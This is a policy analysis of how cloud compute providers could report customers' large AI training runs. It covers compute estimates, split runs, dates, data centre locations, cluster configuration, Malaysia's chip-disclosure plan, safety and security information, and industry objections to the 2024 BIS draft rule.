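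One proposal is to count the operations used to generate training data when that data depends on the current state of the model. Its example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. The program used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to generate each move and about 10^11 to learn from it, so leaving out the self-play would make the total more than 500 times too small. Reinforcement learning for language models is similar, though the ratio is less extreme. The short formula for language models leaves out generation, so a developer has to add about two operations per weight for every token the model generates. The provider's chip-hours already include these operations.

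Operations are harder to estimate for models built from other models. Erben and colleagues consider a developer that combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 operations, into one. Under the Commission's guidance, the developer adds up the operations used to train all the weights it combined, which gives 10^26. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest model, which gives 10^25. A rule on provider reports has to specify which total its threshold refers to, but the provider can't calculate either one unless it hosted all ten runs.

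Erben and colleagues would also let developers skip detailed tracking of activities that together make up less than 20% of the total. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, spent about that share on training its R1 model further after pre-training, so the exemption could cover a stage that greatly improved the model's reasoning. An exemption by activity wouldn't help providers because, as Erben and colleagues point out, hardware counts can't separate one technique from another unless each runs on its own machines. Erben and colleagues also advise against definitions that exclude particular techniques.

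It makes more sense for the provider to report everything that ran on its machines and to say so. For the worked example, its entry might look like this:

| Line | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 43.2 million on H100 SXM | Invoices |
| Ceiling | 1.54 × 10^26 operations with 16-bit numbers, 3.08 × 10^26 with 8-bit | Invoices and datasheet |
| Likely range | 3.1 × 10^25 to 9.2 × 10^25 with 16-bit numbers | Assumed utilisation of 20% to 60%, not measured |
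| Customer's own total | 5.4 × 10^25 | Customer's declaration, which the provider did not check |
| Scope | Every job on these machines, including experiments and tests, and no work done elsewhere | Provider's records |

The line stating the estimate's scope matters most for the signature, because the provider can swear to an upper limit on the computation its own machines performed, but not on all the computation used to produce the model.

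### Runs divided among accounts or providers

If a developer trains one model through several accounts or with several companies, each provider's ceiling can be accurate and still be little help in estimating the whole run. A provider can link its own accounts that have the same owner, which is one reason to collect ownership details, but it can't link them to accounts at another company.

Seferis and Fist examine whether providers acting together could recognise a divided training run. They compare the problem to bank customers splitting a transaction to stay under a reporting limit. Their analysis is theoretical. They set out what they assume providers can record, describe a procedure that finds related jobs and adds up their computation, and consider whether it would catch each kind of division they think plausible.

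They conclude that detection is probably feasible with current training methods. They expect the procedure to need regular revision and acknowledge that it might fail if developers found ways to train large models on separate machines that communicate very little. They did not run the procedure on data from real clusters, and they give no error rates. They did not need it to be precise, because they would rather investigate some innocent customers than miss a run. That preference is easier to defend if the first step is to ask the customer a question rather than make a formal accusation.

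The procedure depends on providers sharing data that they now keep to themselves. For each large job, a provider would have to record the verified customer, the amount of computation, the dates, and the volume of data moved in and out, then pass this record to the other providers or to a central body. Providers would have to record jobs well below the reporting threshold, because a run above the threshold can be divided into parts that fall below it. Heim and colleagues add that providers should report the rate of computation as well as the total, since a high rate can show that a customer has the capacity for a reportable run even when its total with one provider is below the threshold.

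Seferis and Fist believe this sharing could protect privacy if providers replaced customers' names with codes. Every provider would have to use the same code for the same customer, including for subsidiaries under a common owner. A central body is the better choice to assign the codes, because cloud companies that exchanged lists of their largest customers would be giving competitors commercially valuable information. A code would also hide little when only a handful of developers rent clusters of this size.

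Their proposal also assumes that fewer than ten providers can host the largest runs and that each knows its real customer. Resellers weaken the second assumption. The providers are subject to different governments, and Seferis and Fist regard reaching agreement among the United States, the EU and China as the main obstacle. They suggest that providers might start sharing voluntarily before such an agreement.

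Until an organization collects these reports, a provider can ask the customer whether it is training the same model anywhere else. The provider would record the reply as a customer statement, next to the figures for its own machines.

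## Dates, location and cluster configuration

The accuracy of an upper limit on operations depends on the accuracy of the dates and chip counts used to calculate it. The provider can establish both from its own records, but "dates" or "location" on a form can refer to something the provider doesn't know, such as the day training began or the country where the engineers work.

### Reservation dates and run dates

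A reservation starts when the customer gets access to the machines and ends when it gives them back. The provider's allocation logs and invoices record both dates. A training run starts when the customer launches the main job, and only the customer can say in advance when that will be. The 2024 proposal called for anticipated dates, so a provider would often have been passing on its customer's plans.

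A developer's cluster reservation can last weeks longer than its training run. A developer with a new cluster usually tests the hardware and tries small experiments first, and it may keep the machines after the main job to refine the model or serve users. Suppose Example Labs reserves 40,000 H100s from 10 March to 30 June but trains only from 20 March to 25 May. The chips could perform at most 3.9 × 10^26 operations with 16-bit numbers over the 113 days of the reservation, and 2.3 × 10^26 over the 67 days of the run. The lower figure is closer to the compute actually used for training, but the provider can attest only to the higher one, because the run dates came from the customer.

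After a run, the provider can estimate the start and end dates from its own power and network readings. This should work well for a long, steady pre-training run, since the power draw of 40,000 H100s changes by many megawatts when the job starts or stops.

Job logs may not clearly show when a training run started and ended, because hardware failures can split it into many jobs. Erben and colleagues note that in a cluster of 100,000 accelerators some hardware fails about every 30 minutes. If every failure stopped the job, the logs would show a 60-day run as nearly 2,900 short ones. The researchers suggest that regulators accept totals and averages from developers instead of a log for each chip. A provider could likewise report one start and one end, and mention only long interruptions. Short interruptions hardly affect the size of a run. For example, failures every three hours reduced the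 efficiency of Meta's Llama 3 training by an estimated 1%.

Some runs may have no clear end. Erben and colleagues expect that developers could move towards continuous training, in which they keep updating an existing model and computation accumulates gradually. The provider would still have its reservation dates and could report chip-hours for each quarter.

### When the provider should file

A government that wants early notice has to accept a less certain report. Erben and colleagues examine this trade-off for developers, who must notify the Commission under Article 52(1) of the EU's AI Act within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. They divide a project into six stages, with approximate timings because companies disclose little about how they plan a run. The last column below adds what a compute provider would typically know at each stage.

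| Stage | Timing | What the developer knows | What the compute provider knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3–12 months before training | Design ideas, maximum computing available | Capacity under negotiation or contract |
| Model design | 1–3 months before | Rough number of weights, amount of data | Planned delivery date |
| Scaling experiments | 2–6 weeks before | Settings it has tested on smaller runs | Use of any machines already delivered |
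| Commitment of resources | Days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration | Size and layout of the allocation |
| Start of training | Day 0 | Actual performance | First power and network readings |
| Completion | Usually 2–6 months after the start | Final total | Final chip-hours |

Erben and colleagues recommend notification at the commitment stage, when the developer has a reliable estimate but has not yet used most of the computation. Their timing for this stage is inconsistent. Their table puts it days to two weeks before training, while their summary gives one to three weeks in one passage and three to four weeks in another.

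The difference matters because of the two-week deadline. A developer that becomes certain one week before training and uses the full two weeks would notify the Commission a week after training began. One that becomes certain four weeks before training would have to notify it at least two weeks before the start.

A compute provider could file at other moments, and each would give officials something different.

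A report made when the contract is signed would probably come during planning, because a developer that needs tens of thousands of chips has to arrange them months ahead. The provider can state exactly what it has sold at that point, but the size of the run is very uncertain and the customer may change its plans. The 15-day deadline in section 7.308 would often have led to a report at this stage. Notice this early is useful mainly to a government that might act before training starts.

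When a training run starts, the provider knows that the customer has the machines and can see a large job begin. Erben and colleagues consider a report at this point late for prevention, because the developer has already committed its resources. It is still early enough for a government to prepare to test the finished model. If testers need four weeks to prepare, a report at the start of a two-month run leaves them about a month to spare.

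A provider can't see when a training run crosses a compute threshold, so the crossing is a poor trigger for a report. With 20,000 H100s and 16-bit numbers, the cluster's maximum possible compute passes 10^26 operations after about 59 days. At 35% utilisation, the run itself would take about 167 days to get there, so it would not cross the threshold in a 90-day rental even though the maximum would. The provider could also calculate the 59 days when it signs the contract, so it has little reason to wait until then to report.

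When a training run ends, the provider has exact chip-hours, which an official can compare with the developer's total. By then it is too late to influence the training.

A notice shortly before the customer gets access to the machines and a closing report with actual dates and chip-hours would provide most of the benefit. Erben and colleagues want developers to give notice when they commit resources, when training is complete, and when the model is final. A provider can't give that last notice because it doesn't know when the developer considers a model finished.

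Long rentals need interim reports. For continuous training, Erben and colleagues propose that developers give notice when they commit to a programme they expect to exceed the threshold within a set period. A provider could apply a similar test by adding up a customer's chip-hours over the past twelve months, for example.

### Location

A provider should report the street address of each building that holds its accelerators and the number of accelerators there. Cloud companies' region names are too vague, because a region can contain several data centres many kilometres apart. Officials can use the address to determine which country's authorities could inspect the machines or order the operator to keep its logs.

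**Several sites.** The largest jobs are starting to outgrow individual sites, so a report may need to give more than one address. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (2026) describes three levels of network. "Scale-up" links join accelerators inside one tightly integrated system, "scale-out" networks join servers within a data centre, and "scale-across" networks join buildings, campuses or regions. In 2026 Google introduced Virgo, a network intended to treat a whole campus as one system. Long connections still slow a job down, because signals take time to travel and traffic can become congested.

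A report on a training run split across several sites should list, for each site, the number of chips, the dates and the speed of the links to the other sites, and then give one total. Without the total, a large run could look like several small ones. Executive Order 14110 had a similar gap. Its interim criteria counted only a cluster in a single data centre, so a developer that put half its accelerators on each of two campuses might have fallen outside them.

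The November 2026 rule closes that gap for licences by including "linked data centers", which Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describe as facilities whose physical or digital connections let them operate together by sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data. This definition is probably too broad for a training-run report, because cloud companies routinely copy data and move users' requests between sites over links that may be far too slow to train a model. A better test is whether accelerators at the different sites worked on the same job. A provider that runs all the sites can check this from the traffic between them.

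The owner of a leased data centre building may not own anything inside it. When BIS revised its authorisation programme for data centres in January 2025, it allowed for projects in which different parties own the data centre, guard it, own the servers, handle computer security and use the computing power, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). BIS has since rescinded most of that rule, but the same division of roles complicates any report on a training run.

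A provider that rents halls from a landlord can vouch for the address and its own servers, but the landlord may hold the meter readings and building entry records. The provider should therefore name the landlord and say who took any power measurements it relies on. If the customer owns the accelerators and rents only space and electricity, no one is selling it computing power. The landlord could then report the address and power supply, but it would have to rely on the customer for information about the chips unless it inspected the racks.

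A developer may have its headquarters in Singapore, its engineers in Canada and its rented accelerators in Malaysia. The report therefore needs separate fields for the location of the data centre and the location of the customer's staff. The provider knows where the data centre is, but has to ask the customer where its staff are or infer it from logins.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's limit on remote access depends on where the customer's parent has its headquarters, while its extra licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries depends on where the chips go. A report with a single field for "country" would not help an official apply either test.

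### What the configuration shows

The configuration is the hardware and its layout. Four details would be enough for most purposes, and each lets an analyst infer something different.

| Detail | Where the provider gets it | What an analyst can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator model | Equipment inventory | Peak speed and rated power of each chip |
| Number of accelerators | Allocation log | Peak speed of the cluster and, with the dates, the largest possible run |
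| Network speed | Specifications of switches and cables | Whether the machines could train one large model efficiently |
| Linkage | Network plan | How many accelerators could work on the same job |

An official can use the accelerator model and the number of accelerators to work out how long the customer would need to reach a threshold. This table is for H100 modules using 16-bit numbers, assuming that all the accelerators work on one job.

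| H100s | 10^25 operations at full speed | 10^26 operations at full speed | 10^26 operations at 35% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 23 days | 234 days | 1.8 years |
| 20,000 | 6 days | 59 days | 167 days |
| 100,000 | 1.2 days | 12 days | 33 days |

A customer with 5,000 H100s for three months can't reach 10^26 operations, regardless of what it tells the provider. A customer with 100,000 could get there in about a month at ordinary efficiency, and an official might reasonably want to know about that customer before the run starts.

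How chips are connected can change the size of the largest possible training run, even when the number of chips and the dates stay the same. If 20,000 H100s share one fast network for 90 days, the largest possible run is about 1.54 × 10^26 operations. If they form four clusters of 5,000 with only slow connections between them, each cluster could perform at most 3.8 × 10^25. The customer would struggle to train a single model above 10^26 on the four clusters, although its invoices would be the same in both cases.

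In its September 2024 proposal, BIS defined a cluster as machines "transitively connected" by a network faster than 300 gigabits a second (quoted in Steptoe, 2024). If machine A has a link that fast to B, and B has one to C, all three belong to the same cluster even if A and C have no direct link. A fixed threshold is easy to apply, but an owner could avoid it by connecting two halves of a cluster at 290 gigabits a second. BIS expected to update its technical limits as hardware improved. A provider's report should give the actual network speed so that officials can judge the cluster without first rewriting the rule.

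Configuration belongs to the richer report, but the provider has nearly all of it in its own records. The provider bought the switches, laid out the network and assigned the machines, so a company officer can attest to these facts from the inventory and the network plan. Even a customer that installs its own operating system can't change how many accelerators are in the racks. The main exception is hardware that belongs to the customer.

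Reporting the number of accelerators also fills a gap in section 7.308, which included the chip's model but not the number. Erben and colleagues would also have developers report the type and number of chips for each phase of training and, where a run spans distant sites, possibly the network. An official could then compare two independent accounts of the hardware. If the developer lists 30,000 accelerators and the provider 20,000, the developer has made a mistake or used another supplier. Erben and colleagues consider hardware figures typically less sensitive than the model's design and the size of its training data.

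### Converting the 12 million limit

The November 2026 rule measures hardware in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H100 module working with 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 989 × 16, or about 15,800. With 8-bit numbers the speed doubles and the length halves, so the TPP stays the same.

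The rule's limit of 12 million aggregate TPP is therefore about 760 H100 modules, or about 990 of the slower H100 cards. The Vanguard USA (2026) cites the technology news site TechCrunch for a rounder figure of 750 H100s or H200s.

For 16-bit numbers, dividing the limit of 12 million by 16 gives 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second. At full speed, the hardware would need about 150 days to perform 10^25 operations and a little over four years to perform 10^26. With 8-bit numbers, it would take half as long. With 16-bit numbers and a more realistic 35% utilisation, it would need well over a year for 10^25 and about twelve years for 10^26.

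The November limit applies to the computing power restricted companies can access at one moment, while a training threshold applies to the total operations any customer runs over time. The two tests therefore cover different customers, as these invented examples show.

| Customer | Aggregate TPP | Over the November limit? | Could it reach 10^26 operations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese company running a chatbot on 1,000 H100s for a year | 15.8 million | Yes | No, at most 3.1 × 10^25 |
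| Chinese company training a model on 700 H100s for a year | 11.1 million | No | No, at most 2.2 × 10^25 |
| Canadian company training a model on 20,000 H100s for 90 days | 316 million | Doesn't apply | Yes, at most 1.5 × 10^26 |
| Chinese company training a model on 20,000 H100s for 90 days | 316 million | Yes | Yes, at most 1.5 × 10^26 |

The chatbot would appear on a list of licence applications but not on a list of training runs above 10^26 operations, and the Canadian developer would appear only on the second. A government that cares about both can't rely on either list alone, but it could apply both tests to a provider's report that gave the customer's ultimate parent, the chip model, the number of chips and the dates.

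Measuring TPP correctly may be harder than converting it, because Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer find it unclear whether a data centre must add up the capacity it gives to separate restricted customers. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 500 H100s at one site, each has 7.9 million TPP and together they have 15.8 million. The firm advises companies to document the counting method they use. A training-run report avoids this difficulty if it lists each customer's allocation separately, because officials can then add up the figures as the law requires.

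### Malaysia's plan to count chips

Some governments want data centres to disclose their hardware whether or not it is used to train models. Malaysia announced the most detailed plan of late 2026, after allegations that companies had used its data centres to get around American chip controls.

On 12 November, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said a new law would require data centres to disclose their electricity use and the number of graphics processing units (GPUs, chips such as the H100) they import. He also wanted to know their locations and the operators and large cloud companies behind them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). Malaysia had approved 117 data centre projects, of which 55 were operating. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) described the law as still under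 consideration and the disclosure questions as ones for companies planning to build data centres.

Johari said that some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported GPUs and later shipped them abroad. But six days later, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, he said that Malaysia had not yet received evidence that tenants had re-exported chips in violation of American rules.

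The plan then narrowed, so that operators would declare only GPUs under American export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), and the Digital Ministry expected to bring a data centre bill to Parliament in 2027. The trade ministry did not yet have details of operators' customers in China. The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* reported that on 1 December Johari told Parliament that officials did not know who was importing the chips and that he had asked the United States for a list.

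Malaysia's questions would produce a register of sites and hardware. The register would help an official check the location and chip count in a provider's report, but it would contain no dates of use or network layout. The number of imported chips also doesn't show the size of a cluster, because a building with 20,000 imported GPUs might house one developer or hundreds of small tenants.

Electricity use is a rough check on the declared number of chips. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* calls it virtually impossible to work out the number from power alone. Nvidia rates its B200 module at 1,000 watts and the H100 at 700, so 14 megawatts could mean 14,000 B200s or 20,000 H100s. Chips do not always draw their rated power, and processors, storage and cooling add an amount that varies between buildings. Chips may also sit uninstalled for months. The minister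 did not say whether operators would have to declare GPU models, which would remove the uncertainty about rated power, or serial numbers, which would let inspectors identify individual chips.

Power readings can still reveal a large discrepancy. If a provider declared 20,000 working H100s at a site that drew only one megawatt for several months, most of the chips would have to be switched off or somewhere else.

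Many operators could not answer even the question about chips from their own records. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told The Straits Times that companies which provide only the building and its infrastructure may know little about who ultimately uses the computing power, and that confidentiality agreements bind most operators. He wanted Malaysia to set up a secure reporting channel first. Such an operator would probably have to ask its tenants how many GPUs they had installed, and its declaration would be a customer statement unless somebody counted the machines.

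## Intended use, safety measures and security measures

A provider that has to report on a model's purpose, safety or security must often get the information from its customer. Security is a partial exception, because the provider guards the building and the machines that hold the model's weights.

### What the model is for

A provider's information about a model's intended use is the customer's own statement, usually made in a sales call, the contract or a questionnaire. For example, an account manager may note that Example Labs wants 40,000 accelerators to train an assistant for office work. The contract may contain a clause on use, though standard cloud contracts mostly list what a customer must not do, such as attack other computers.

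ITIF, a Washington think tank, argues in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that American cloud companies don't collect information about why customers use their services, partly because legitimate uses are none of their business. It also argues that foreign customers don't want the American government to have this information, since their plans may include trade secrets. A customer with that worry would probably give the vaguest answer the form allowed, such as "developing AI products," which would be true of nearly every company that rents a large cluster.

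The developer of a general-purpose model may not know the full answer either. Feldgoise and Dohmen (2024), two analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, point out that the harm a model causes depends largely on how people use it, which nobody knows until it is in use. They mention cybercriminals who used Llama 2, which Meta had released for anyone to download. Even if Meta had described its intentions accurately and its provider had copied them into a report, an official would have learned nothing about the criminals.

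A model's ordinary uses can also go beyond those its developer declared. Suppose Example Labs declares in March that it is training an office assistant. By October, a hospital chain has adapted the model to summarise patient records, and a security firm is using it to look for flaws in software. The March declaration was honest but described only the one product Example Labs planned.

BIS didn't include intended use in the 2024 draft. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin explains that the duty to report depended on what the model could technically do, whatever the foreign customer's motives. Feldgoise and Dohmen thought that any model able to write computer code would qualify, which included most of the latest language models. A statement of purpose might have helped an official decide which reports to read first, but relying on it would have let customers influence the priority of their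 own reports.

Officials would often learn more by asking customers about something they already know than by asking them to state a purpose. Executive Order 14110, for example, set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A thousand H100s could perform that many operations in about 28 hours at full speed, or in a little over three days at 35% utilisation. Rentals of that size are common, so a provider can't identify these runs by size. It can't see the training data either, so it has to ask the customer. The question "Will you train mainly on biological sequence data?" has a definite answer before the run starts. An investigator who later obtained the data could prove that the answer was false, which is much harder to do with a stated purpose.

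### Planned tests, safeguards and risk assessments

Developers of large models commonly test them for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws or giving useful advice on making a pathogen. Before training starts, a developer can only describe the tests it plans to run. A provider could copy the plan into its report, but it would have no evidence that the tests later took place.

Some of the tests may run on the provider's machines. They consist of putting questions to the model, so they look like any other inference, and the provider couldn't tell a test on pathogens from one on school mathematics without access to the customer's code and data. Outside testers may also use the developer's website or another company's machines, and the provider wouldn't see those tests.

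The results can also go out of date before the model is finished. Feldgoise and Dohmen describe a developer that trains a model several times, crossing the compute threshold each time. The model shows no worrying capability after the first round but has one by the last, so the first results, if attached to the provider's report, would not describe the model that the developer released. Feldgoise and Dohmen add that developers often don't understand such capabilities until testers have tried hard to bring them out, and sometimes only after the model has done harm.

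Safeguards are measures that keep a finished model from helping with something dangerous. A developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, or run a second program that blocks them. Refusal training is a form of fine-tuning, and to a compute provider it looks the same as fine-tuning for better grammar. The blocking program runs wherever the developer serves the model, which may be another company's data centre. So even a provider that watched the whole training run would not know how well the safeguards work.

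Under section 7.301 of the U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024), a model could count as a "dual-use foundation model" even if its developer supplied it with safeguards against unsafe uses. That was sensible, because someone who steals the weights gets the model without any separate program that blocks unsafe uses, and can often train the model to stop refusing.

The provider can at least keep a copy of the customer's risk assessment. One of the provider's officers could attest that Example Labs supplied a 60-page assessment on 1 March, but not that the assessment's conclusions are sound. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade body for cloud, hosting and domain-name companies, doubts that infrastructure companies have staff who could judge whether a customer's model meets a technical definition. It is probably right about its own members, most of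 which are small or medium-sized.

This is less true of Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which develop models themselves, but a developer that rents a cluster from one of them would be giving a competitor a list of its model's weaknesses. The developer might refuse for that reason alone, and an official who read "no assessment supplied" could not tell whether it had done no assessment or was protecting its secrets.

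### Who guards the weights

Roughly speaking, the provider secures its equipment and the customer secures the software it runs on that equipment. Cloud companies call this shared responsibility.

| Measure | Who controls it | What the provider can attest to |
|---|---|---|
| Guards, locks and cameras | Provider or its landlord | The measures in force and the log of visitors |
| Access by the provider's staff | Provider | Which employees could reach the machines, and when they did |
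| Separation from other customers | Provider | Which servers and network links the customer had to itself |
| Encryption of stored data | Provider supplies it, and the customer often holds the keys | Whether encryption was on in the provider's own storage |
| Accounts and permissions | Customer | The options on offer and, for some services, the settings the customer chose |
| Copying of the weights | Customer | How much data left the cluster, and when |

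The provider's share of the security work depends on the type of rental. If the customer rents virtual machines, the provider maintains the software underneath them. On bare metal, the customer has to keep the operating system up to date. If the customer brings its own servers, the provider is responsible for little more than the building, power and network connection. Readers of a report that lists security measures without naming the type of rental could therefore assume the provider is doing work that nobody is doing.

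Independent audits can support what the provider reports about its own security. A SOC 2 report, for example, contains an accounting firm's opinion on a company's security controls, and the more demanding version tests whether those controls worked over a period of months. Certification bodies check whether companies meet ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. BSA (2024), a trade association whose members include Microsoft and Oracle, suggested that BIS rely on ISO certifications when deciding which providers to exempt from identity checks. A training-run report could use the same evidence if the provider named the auditor, the period and the buildings covered. The buildings matter because an audit of an older data centre is poor evidence about one that opened last month.

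These audits don't cover the customer. A SOC 2 report usually lists controls that the auditor assumes customers will carry out themselves, such as deleting the accounts of staff who leave. If Example Labs stores its encryption keys in a folder that half the company can open, its weights are badly exposed even if its provider's audit is excellent.

The provider may see some effects of a customer's decisions. For example, a model with 400 billion weights, stored as 16-bit numbers, takes up 800 gigabytes, and the provider's switches could record a transfer of that size leaving the cluster. A backup by the developer would leave much the same record as a theft, so the provider could report the transfer without interpreting it and let an official ask the developer about it.

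### The two security items in section 7.308

The 2024 draft asked for policies on protecting trained weights and for security incidents over four years, without specifying whose. BIS could have turned the policies item into two questions:

- How did the provider protect the buildings, machines and networks used for this run, and who audited those measures?
- How does the customer manage its accounts and keys, and who may copy the weights?

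The provider can attest to the answer to the first question. The second is for the customer to answer, and if the provider had to include that answer in its report, it could attest only to having received it.

Whether a provider can report a theft depends partly on how the thief got in. If one of the provider's technicians copied a disk, or an intruder broke into the cluster from another customer's machine, the provider should be able to investigate and report the theft. An intruder who used a password stolen from an engineer at Example Labs would be much harder for the provider to notice, because its logs would show a valid login followed by a download. Voci (2024), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, notes that attackers increasingly avoid detection by using valid credentials.

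The customer may not know about a theft either. ITIF mentions Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed hacking group that kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years, longer than the four years the draft covered. A company answering honestly could therefore state only that it knows of no incident, which falls short of the "complete" report that the draft's certificate required.

A narrower incident question would suit providers better. BIS could have asked only about known incidents that affected the machines in the report or the systems protecting them. A provider would then disclose a breach only when it was relevant to this customer's weights.

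### What companies and researchers objected to

BIS received 522 submissions on the draft, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*. Many of the most detailed came from trade associations, which had an interest in a lighter rule but also knew what their members could see.

**Visibility.** BSA wrote that providers generally can't see a customer's security incidents because they have no view into its systems, and that many contracts forbid them to look at its data. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) and ten other trade bodies wrote in a letter that providers "do not readily have access" to customers' training or cybersecurity practices, so the draft was not practical to implement. ITIF compared cloud companies with banks, which must report suspicious payments. A bank's report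 is useful because the bank sees the content of the payment, whereas a cloud company generally doesn't see its customer's content.

These objections are persuasive about safety tests and the customer's own security, but weaker about the training run itself. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition claimed that providers have no way of knowing when a customer is training any AI model, which is hard to reconcile with the later experiments that detected training from power and chip readings. Those experiments used small jobs, but few of the coalition's members are likely to rent out clusters of 20,000 accelerators anyway.

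BIS seems to have expected providers to monitor their customers. Section 7.304 of the draft would have required providers to describe the tools they used to detect training runs that could produce a covered model. The draft didn't explain what a provider without such tools should write. This weakens Lu's claim that the draft required providers only to report what they already knew.

**Privacy law.** BSA also argued that the reports would break the Stored Communications Act, which restricts what computing services may tell the government about their customers. The government normally needs a subpoena for basic details such as names, addresses and payment sources, a court order for other records, and a warrant for the content of communications. The identity details in the draft closely match the first category, and BSA thought details of the training run would fall into one of the other two.

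The Act also allows disclosure with consent, as BSA acknowledges. A provider could write that consent into its contract, although a customer might argue in court that consent isn't voluntary when the government makes every American provider demand it. Congress could remove the doubt by creating an exception. The problem affects a short report as much as a long one, since the Act protects even the customer's name.

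BIS estimated that an identity check would take 20 minutes and cost $39. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition compared this with a survey of banks in which a single review took 31 to 210 days and cost $500 to $4,500. The survey came from Fenergo, which sells software for such checks, so its figures may be high. One of the coalition's members estimated that a smaller company would need a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up an identification programme.

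Most of this cost would come from checking ordinary accounts. A customer renting 20,000 accelerators for 90 days at $2 per chip-hour would pay about $86 million, and even a $4,500 review would add only about 0.005%. BIS's upper estimate of the companies affected included almost 2,000 resellers, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Voci asked for lighter duties for small providers, but a training-run report with a high threshold would exempt most of them without a special rule.

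Amazon warned that the draft could drive customers to foreign cloud companies or to less secure machines of their own (Friedman, 2024, *Amazon Web Services raises concerns over Commerce Dept. proposal*). Feldgoise and Dohmen partly shared this concern. They supported the identity checks but advised BIS to delay the training-report requirement until American allies had adopted similar rules, because allied governments might object to the United States collecting information about their developers' models. Heim and colleagues, who favour a larger role for providers, also think their scheme depends on many countries adopting it.

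CCIA and its co-signatories suggested limiting the AI reports to customers from countries of concern. That would exempt customers from allied countries, but a developer from a country of concern could rent through a company elsewhere. Collecting less information about each customer would also reduce the objection. A foreign developer may accept the US government knowing that it rented a large cluster, but object to sending its test plans and a history of thefts.

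**Liability.** BSA considered the draft's criminal penalties, including prison, disproportionate and its civil penalties sufficient. The Global Network Initiative (GNI), which works on privacy and free expression online, warned that individual senior managers might be liable. The provision it cited covers voluntary programmes for preventing abuse, but an officer who signed a training-run report could face a similar risk.

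An officer who unknowingly repeats a customer's lie has a smaller risk of prison than these comments suggest, because the draft reserved criminal penalties for wilful violations. The civil penalties did not require wilfulness and covered false statements made "directly or indirectly through any other person", so a company could have had to pay a large fine for a customer's false answer that it could not check.

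To prevent this, the Internet Infrastructure Coalition asked BIS to let providers rely on customers' certifications. It cited a federal rule on television captions that lets a distributor rely on a programme maker's certificate unless the distributor knows, or should know, that the certificate is false. This would be a fair standard for stated purposes, test plans and customers' security policies.

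The coalition wanted to go further and let providers rely on customers to say whether a model was covered. A developer could then prevent a report by giving one false answer. BIS could have protected providers that passed on a customer's answers in good faith while still requiring them to file based on their own allocation records.

### Asking the developer instead

BSA proposed that foreign customers, rather than providers, notify the American government when they gain access to a very large, defined amount of computing power, such as 10^26 operations. The provider would only check that the customer had done so. BSA also wanted an international arrangement in which developers report their compute to their home governments, which share the information with each other.

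This would solve several of the problems above. The developer would be responsible for its own claims, and a competing provider would not have to read its safety plans. This would also reduce the conflict with the Stored Communications Act, because customers may disclose their own information. The agency could issue a receipt number, which the provider would confirm before giving the developer access to the machines.

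Developers already have to tell authorities or the public much of what the disputed fields would contain. The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026 and covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Some of its duties apply only to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

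| Subject | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The model's intended tasks, in documents that the regulator can request | Intended uses, which the developer publishes when it releases the model |
| Compute | Notice that a model will cross the threshold, and the total in the same documents | No figure, although the law applies only above 10^26 operations |
| Testing | Evaluation results, with adversarial tests for models that pose systemic risk | A published summary of assessments of catastrophic risk, from large developers |
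| Security | Adequate protection of a systemic-risk model and its physical infrastructure | A published account of how large developers secure unreleased weights |
| Incidents | Serious incidents involving systemic-risk models, without undue delay | Critical safety incidents, generally within 15 days |

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours.

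These laws are a better source than a provider's report for nearly everything about purpose and testing, since they put the duty on the company that has the evidence. But California requires the account of intended uses only with the finished model, months after a provider would have reported the run. Its definition of a critical incident also covers stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury, so a developer could lose its weights to a foreign intelligence service without having to report a critical incident. The security item in section 7.308 was broader.

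Developers usually give information to compute providers, but in Europe the duty to protect physical infrastructure reverses this. A developer that rents its cluster can't vouch for the locks and guards, so it has to ask its provider. The provider's audited statement about its buildings would therefore be useful in the developer's file as well as in the provider's own report.

### What providers could still add

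The laws above don't reach some developers. A foreign company might train a model on American machines, use it only in its own country, and file nothing with the EU or California. The American government can't easily compel such a company to answer questions about purpose and safety, but it can regulate the compute provider, which can require answers as a condition of access. This is the best argument for involving providers in these questions.

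The customer could write the answer instead of the provider. Under BSA's proposal, the foreign customer would file its own statement, and the provider would withhold the machines until it did. The government might never be able to fine a customer that lied, whether the lie appeared in the customer's own statement or in the provider's report. In either case, the practical sanction is loss of access to the machines.

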